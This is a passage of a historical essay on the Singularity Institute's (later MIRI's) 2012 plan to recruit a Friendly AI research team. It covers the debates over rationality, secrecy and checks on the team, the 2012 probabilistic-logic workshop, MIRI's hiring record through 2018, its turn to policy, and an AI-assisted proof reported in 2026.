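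In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser answered that Karnofsky had misunderstood the term "rationality". He wrote that rationality, as cognitive science uses the term, only weakly predicts success in life, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable route. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people. But he conceded that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, and that the Institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. He helped launch CFAR partly because the staff needed to improve.

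These were substantial concessions, but Muehlhauser did not answer the charge about hiring. His defence also made his plan harder to carry out, because if rationality hardly shows in what people achieve, the Institute had no outward sign of which recruits were unusually rational. Staff would have had to trust their own impressions, and people tend to find those who agree with them reasonable. The plan's third step, which kept only the students who became deeply committed, would have removed those who listened to the arguments and remained doubtful.

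### A secret team and its rivals

Muehlhauser had argued that building toward a team would be useful even if the Institute never hosted one. One commenter thought the attempt could do harm, because AI developers would be less willing to listen to a competitor and could dismiss its warnings as self-serving. The commenter also thought that recruiting mathematicians to work out the Institute's theories would make the Institute look like a group of cranks whose message was "we already know the truth, now we just need people to prove it."

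Another reader replied that outsiders might take the Institute more seriously if it showed some knowledge of AGI design, provided it published part of the work. The commenter agreed, but understood that the Institute would not release any advances in AGI, and invented a conversation to show how that would sound. In it, a donor backs slowly away after asking who is on the team and hearing that the Institute is training high-school students because it could find no researchers it trusted, that its leader has written a fantastic Harry Potter story, and that all the results are secret.

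Secrecy might also fail. One reader wrote that if the Institute's safety depended on perfect silence from even half a dozen researchers, by its own standards it should not be trying to build Friendly AI. Another thought a member who left for Google might do some good there by reporting dangerous projects or warning the Institute of discoveries that undermined its work. A third made one of the thread's few proposals for gathering evidence about trustworthiness, suggesting that someone find out whether people with government security clearances misuse what they know after changing jobs.

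At least one supporter thought the Institute's best hope was to influence the developers most likely to build AGI. The Institute had had a little success at this. Muehlhauser said that Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, had become quite safety-conscious and supported the Institute.

Publishing more would have made the Institute more credible, but it would still have been a rival. Muehlhauser could have reduced the rivalry by promising that the team would only analyse designs and look for faults. But the June post had placed most of the team's work in AI architectures, so readers had good reason to expect a competitor.

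### Whether the team would know when to stop

Dai had raised a more basic worry in May, before the plan appeared. One possible answer to doubts about Friendly AI was that it was too early to decide, and that someone should first investigate whether it was feasible and safe. Dai understood this to be the standard view at the Institute, though Yudkowsky might not share it. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (Wei Dai, 2012), Dai accepted this reasoning but argued that even the investigation would be dangerous unless the investigators were very rational. They might overestimate their own abilities, and therefore the safety of a design. They might also be unwilling to write off a large body of theory they had developed, or become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If the team did decide to give up, members who disagreed could leave with dangerous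 knowledge and start their own AGI projects.

Readers suggested checks from other fields. One pointed to a NASA software group whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its engineers. Another described how cryptographers choose standard algorithms by having dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's. The Institute could also split its researchers into two groups, one trying to prove a design feasible and the other to disprove it, and perhaps have them swap roles partway through.

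One commenter used the example of two proofreaders to explain why such groups should work independently. Suppose one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is *ab/c*. If the lists contain 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. The proofreaders have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

The method underestimates the number of remaining errors if both proofreaders overlook the same kinds of error. Another reader quoted a 1997 paper by Hatton, which described an experiment where separate programmers tended to make the same mistakes. Hatton still concluded that several average versions of a program are better than one good version. Rival teams would probably have helped the Institute too, but less than their number suggested if it had trained them all in the same ideas.

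Shulman replied to Dai with his answer from 2011: a small team with very high standards of proof that would abandon any design it could not show to be safe. In August 2013 Dai responded with *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Wei Dai, 2013). He argued that any design for Friendly AI would contain answers to philosophical questions and might fix them permanently, yet philosophers have almost never settled a significant question for good. A commenter objected that solved philosophical problems become part of science, and people stop counting them as philosophy. Dai answered that people could check the solutions to those problems by proof or experiment, which did not seem to be true of the problems in Friendly AI.

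Yudkowsky did not think other philosophers' record applied to him. He expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once all confusion was gone, and he said that philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed "like entirely different sorts of creatures". Dai worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to solve the problems than that he would get them wrong without realising it. He recalled that Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Dai found the solution unsatisfactory and had written several posts explaining why.

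Another participant gave Dai a better reply than Yudkowsky did, arguing that developers might not need to settle these questions if they could build an AI that pursued what people would want after thinking for longer, or that left people in control. Dai thought specifying "thought longer" or "in control" was itself a hard philosophical problem. The participant answered that people can often achieve something without being able to define it formally. Neither persuaded the other, but the reply shows that Dai's pessimism depended on the kind of AI the team would try to build.

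Dai and Muehlhauser also resumed the discussion under the 2012 post. Muehlhauser said he had nothing special to add about keeping a team sane, called the proposed checks reasonable, and asked whether the question affected any immediate decision. Dai said it did, because every check would at least double the resources that Friendly AI required and would slow the team down while less careful developers went ahead. A reader had similarly argued in 2012 that a project with few safeguards could start with less money and would probably finish first. Dai concluded that if safe work required so many more resources, MIRI's research might do more harm by bringing AGI closer than good by making it safer.

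Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He had always assumed that Friendly AI would need enormous resources, including for information security and for checking philosophical arguments. He thought a nonprofit had only a slim chance of building it before the rest of the world built AGI, but he saw other value in MIRI's work. He asked whether Dai would not prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. He also expected researchers to learn by working on the problem how hard it was and which parts they could safely give to outsiders.

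Dai disputed that more safety effort was always better. An AI with goals unrelated to human welfare might wipe people out, but an AI with almost the right goals could do something worse, such as maximise suffering, because a small change can turn a good goal into a terrible one. Muehlhauser agreed that the danger deserved more analysis. He asked how much an attempt to build Friendly AI would raise the probability of an AI with actively bad goals, and how large an increase people should accept. He thought that work on Friendly AI was the best way to find out, and that even Yudkowsky would not go ahead if evidence of the danger mounted.

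Dai was more worried about people outside the team. He thought MIRI's papers would attract people interested only in the technical problems, who would publish papers that attracted more. If MIRI later decided that the work was too dangerous, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?" The checks that readers had proposed would not have helped, since they all applied to people inside the team. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky had suggested the three of them discuss it in person.

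Dai also asked MIRI to publish more of its thinking about strategy so that outsiders could criticise it, which would cost much less than funding rival teams. Muehlhauser replied that he had tried many times to get Yudkowsky and Shulman to write down what they knew, and that paying them more would not make them any faster. He offered to post some quick, unpolished thoughts on one question to see whether they started a useful debate. He later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, although one reader had found the post useful.

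## What the Institute did next, 2012–2026

By the time Dai and Muehlhauser resumed their argument in 2013, the Institute had tried out a small team. For a week in November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, worked on a single mathematical problem at its Berkeley headquarters. Christiano had won a silver medal at the IMO, Bárász had earned a perfect score there, and Herreshoff had received two honorable mentions in the Putnam. This was probably the closest the Institute ever came to the team Muehlhauser had described in June.

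According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the main purpose was to test ideas about the best team size and see whether the problem was tractable. The organisers saw only a small chance of a significant result in one week, but the participants got one, which they estimated was worth one to three papers.

### The problem of a mind that trusts itself

The problem came from the Institute's picture of an AI that rewrites its own code. Before such an AI builds a successor, it needs grounds to trust the successor's reasoning. If both use the same formal system, the AI has to accept that whatever this system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules that out. A consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI could therefore fully trust only a successor with a weaker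 system, and each generation would have a weaker system than the one before. The Institute's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

The workshop made progress on a related barrier. In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a version of "this sentence is false". The four participants replaced truth with probability. Here ℙ(φ) is the probability that a system assigns to a sentence φ, and P(φ) is the system's own symbol for that probability. They wanted the two to agree in the sense that whenever *a* < ℙ(φ) < *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the sentence "*a* < P(φ) < *b*".

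A sentence G that means "P(G) is less than ½" shows why this avoids the paradox. If ℙ(G) were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G itself, a contradiction. If ℙ(G) were above ½, the system would have to assign G probability 0, also a contradiction. But ℙ(G) = ½ causes no contradiction, because the rule gives the system its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. The participants proved that a system can satisfy the rule for all its sentences at once.

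Christiano was the lead author of the resulting paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI (2013) called the result a kind of "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that might lead to a way around the Löbian obstacle, though nobody had yet explored that possibility.

### The turn to technical research

The Institute reorganised around this kind of work. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and put most of the proceeds into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". CFAR was now independent and raising its own money. Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of movement-building had made qualified researchers available, "if we can afford to hire them." The Institute had also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University, and it announced the new name, MIRI, in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

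In April MIRI (2013) set out its new priorities. It would do less public outreach, because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. It would put most of its effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It was in no hurry to hire, partly because it lacked money and partly because a small workshop, at about $5,000, was a cheaper way to learn how to produce such research. Mathematics also attracted academics who had no interest in AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on the first draft within hours of its going online.

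Muehlhauser gave further reasons on 27 October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had been due to attend MIRI's April workshop. He said that technical progress had to start somewhere and nobody else would make it (MIRI, 2014). He expected that only people trying to build the systems could answer some strategic questions, such as how close a Friendly design is to designs that would be worse than human extinction. He also thought that technical problems attracted "higher-g thinkers" (*g* is psychologists' symbol for general intelligence) more easily than strategy did. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on the mathematics and then also think about strategy. He was starting a reading group on Nick Bostrom's unpublished book *Superintelligence*, and its members would include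 some workshop participants.

Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified. He said that people have different relevant skills and that he was "not sure mathematicians have the optimal skillset for this". He also doubted that builders had to design for safety from the ground up, because he thought more technical work on safety would let them add it later.

Muehlhauser's forecast supported Steinhardt's doubt about mathematicians. He said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. He hoped safety-minded builders would choose a cleaner architecture. If they did not, the useful experts would be people who understood the kluge. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could contain a vision system trained statistically, as Google might train one. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable with that if the module only formed beliefs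 about the world and did not choose actions or modify the AI.

In the 2013 exchange with Dai under *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane*, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI was "still years away from successfully recruiting" such a team. In the meantime, he thought it useful to gather very able young people and interest them in Friendly AI theory, strategy and effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career. Dai pointed out that every workshop was about Friendly AI theory and asked what strategic information they had produced, to which Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far".

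### What the workshops found out about recruiting

Thirty-five researchers attended MIRI's five workshops in 2013. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser counted 15 participants with doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three who held university posts as assistant professors or above. Almost all the participants were under 30. Muehlhauser had wanted young recruits in 2012, but he now concluded that MIRI needed more experienced ones, who would know the existing results and how to write for journals.

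Between June and December, 227 people sent serious applications for future workshops. By the end of the year, MIRI had judged 60 of them promising and had 47 left to assess. Of the 60, 23 had already attended a workshop, and about half of those 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. An open invitation could therefore reach able people outside MIRI's circle without a contest or a summer camp.

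The workshops also tested the hope that mathematicians would contribute without caring about AI risk. MIRI described its open problems in a series of papers, talks and LessWrong posts, rather than in the single document Muehlhauser had proposed in 2012. These led to less independent work than he had hoped. He found that someone writing only for a mathematics journal could work all day on something close to the right problem and produce nothing of value to Friendly AI, and that most of the progress came from people who had the larger aim in mind. This is some evidence for his commitment criterion, and a better reason for it than the fear of losing people to Google. But the sample was small, and Muehlhauser was judging value by MIRI's own view of what mattered.

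He estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. At the end of the year it still had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, and four operations staff.

### Whom MIRI hired

That changed sooner than Muehlhauser had predicted. At a party in Berkeley, he announced two full-time researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and told long-standing supporters to note the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." *One medical expansion of MIRI* (Muehlhauser, 2014) contains the text of the speech.

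More researchers joined in 2015, as MIRI reported in *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015). Another group joined in 2017, and MIRI (2017) introduced the first two in March. The table lists the full-time researchers who joined in those years.

| Researcher | Joined | Background and earlier contact with MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | 2014 | Mathematics student in Vienna; wrote on LessWrong; attended four workshops |
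| Nate Soares | 2014 | Studied textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses; attended the December 2013 workshop |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Mathematics doctorate; worked in machine learning; attended the April 2013 workshop |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Master's degree in computer science; did research with MIRI in her spare time |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Mathematics doctorate; co-founded CFAR and SPARC; on the list for the April 2013 workshop |
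| Scott Garrabrant | End of 2015 | Mathematics doctorate; attended MIRI's summer fellows programme |
| Sam Eisenstat | April 2017 | Studied pure mathematics; worked at Google; had already produced results with MIRI |
| Marcello Herreshoff | April 2017 | Mathematics degree; worked at Google; attended the November 2012 workshop |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | Attended the July 2013 workshop |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Co-author of MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction |

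At least six of these ten had first shown their ability at the 2012 and 2013 workshops, or had been invited to them. That is a high yield from a few dozen participants. But people who apply to a workshop on Friendly AI already care about the subject, so they had passed the hardest step of the 2012 plan before MIRI met them. In practice, MIRI still recruited for interest first and ability second, as it had before, but with a much better test of ability. That test was a week of joint research, which also answered critics' doubts that contest problems resembled research.

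LessWrong remained important too. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser noted that those who had contributed most to the research had read Yudkowsky's Sequences, which was partly why MIRI planned to publish them as a book. The essays may have helped readers do the research. Alternatively, MIRI may have valued most the research of people who thought as it did, which would fit Karnofsky's 2012 warning that the Institute listened too much to people who shared its preconceptions.

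When MIRI announced these ten hires, it reported no IMO medals, which were part of the 2012 profile, though some of the ten may have had one. MIRI advertised the olympiad record of only one recruit, Bárász, who had a perfect score. In August 2015 it announced that he would join that autumn, but he deferred for a year. In October 2016 MIRI still listed him as about to start, but he was not among the four new researchers whom MIRI (2017) named the following July. Christiano, the other olympiad medallist from the first workshop, was at OpenAI by November 2017, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

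The remaining criteria are harder to check from outside because MIRI did not publish assessments of anyone's altruism or trustworthiness. The record on commitment is mixed. LaVictoire and Taylor had left by July 2017, each after about two years. Muehlhauser had feared that Google would lure researchers away, but in 2017 Eisenstat and Herreshoff moved from Google to MIRI.

Garrabrant came closest to following the route the plan had laid out. He was finishing a doctorate in combinatorics when he attended the summer programme, and MIRI hired him within months. He then developed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In 2015, Soares had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In a public question session (MIRI 2016), he told supporters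 he thought logical induction had brought such progress on two, perhaps three. Reviewers for the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that Karnofsky led, were unimpressed by the preliminary results, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the finished work was important.

In the same session, Taylor described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who could think about hard philosophical problems and formalise parts of them mathematically. Soares added that such a person would have their own view of the whole problem. These descriptions are closer to Dai's 2012 request for people with both philosophical and mathematical ability than to the original emphasis on olympiad-level mathematics.

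### SPARC and HPMoR

MIRI continued to help fund SPARC, the summer camp, and in 2014 still counted it among its recruiting efforts. MIRI benefited most clearly from the camp's instructors. Christiano was a frequent workshop participant, and Critch joined MIRI's staff. MIRI did not describe any of the researchers it announced between 2014 and 2018 as a former SPARC student. The first students were still at school in 2012, so few could have finished university before about 2017. But MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), which counts the recruits from several other programmes, does not mention SPARC.

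There are even fewer figures on the Institute's use of HPMoR, Yudkowsky's free novel. The December 2012 newsletter thanked a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, whose interest in rationality had begun with the book. Soares later named Dickinson among a handful of individual donors so generous that ten like them would match the Thiel Foundation's yearly gift. In his case, the novel brought the Institute donations rather than mathematical research. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported MIRI, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to olympiad medallists. To measure the effect, someone would have to follow those students into their careers.

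### From mathematicians to engineers

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to do research at GiveWell, and Soares became executive director on 1 June. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser's tenure with making the organisation more professional and improving its reputation among donors and its relations with AI researchers. The routine administrative half of the 2012 plan had therefore largely worked. Ten days into the job, Soares said people were now scarcer than money, though he expected that to reverse by the end of the year.

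The Institute's funding reached the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had thought a team would need. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy, and spent about $3.75 million. Karnofsky, who had severely criticised the Institute in 2012, was by then an advocate of work on AI risk, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016).

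By then MIRI was looking for different people. In its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff said they now expected AGI sooner than before. MIRI continued its mathematical programme but added new lines of research that depended on writing software. These needed a larger team with skills that were "a lot easier to hire for", and MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019.

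MIRI's 2018 recruits were mostly programmers. MIRI (2018) announced the hiring of Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, both software engineers. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) added Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, and James Payor, a silver medalist at the International Olympiad in Informatics. MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists that year. One participant joined full time, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

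MIRI also paid nine interns for an average of about two and a half months each, very close to the three-month trial in the 2012 plan. It wanted to hire three of them and had made offers to two by the following May. At that point it expected to finish 2019 with six to eight new researchers instead of ten.

MIRI disclosed in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had been withholding many results since early 2017, and in 2018 it made nondisclosure the default. The policy followed from the 2012 worry that some research would be dangerous if careless people had it, and it made trustworthy staff more important. It also made MIRI's progress very hard to judge. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area of its mathematical research in 2018. The public results fell short of his forecast in three of the four main areas, but more of the research had stayed private than he expected,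 so the shortfall is weak evidence about MIRI's total progress. Enough donors accepted the secrecy to keep MIRI growing.

### From research to policy

In December 2020 MIRI told supporters that the research it had begun in 2017 had gone more slowly than it had hoped, and that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort.

After several years of looking for an alternative, MIRI (2024) announced that it would now put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI smarter than humans. One reader wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could adapt to work that needed quite different skills.

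Muehlhauser claimed in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* that recruits would be valuable even if the Institute gave up the idea of a team. Soares is the best example in support of this claim. He came to MIRI as a mathematical researcher, ran the organisation from 2015, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. But he is only one person, and researchers who move into management are seldom representative of researchers as a whole.

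At the start of 2026, MIRI was recruiting for a technical governance team, which studies how governments could restrain AI development. In announcing the team's research fellowship, yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) offered eight weeks of work in the first eight months of 2026 and said that a main goal was to find full-time staff. The 2012 plan also included a trial period, but for a team that would work on Friendly AI.

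### When AI can do the mathematics

Muehlhauser had built the plan around mathematical ability because he thought it scarce and hard to teach. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A small safety team no longer needs an olympiad medallist for every new theorem. But AI mathematics doesn't make recruits more likely to meet Muehlhauser's other five criteria: trustworthiness,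 altruism, hard work and determination, commitment to reducing AI risk, and rationality. Someone still has to choose the definitions that the theorems are about, and a team that relies on AI for its mathematics has to know whether it can trust the AI.
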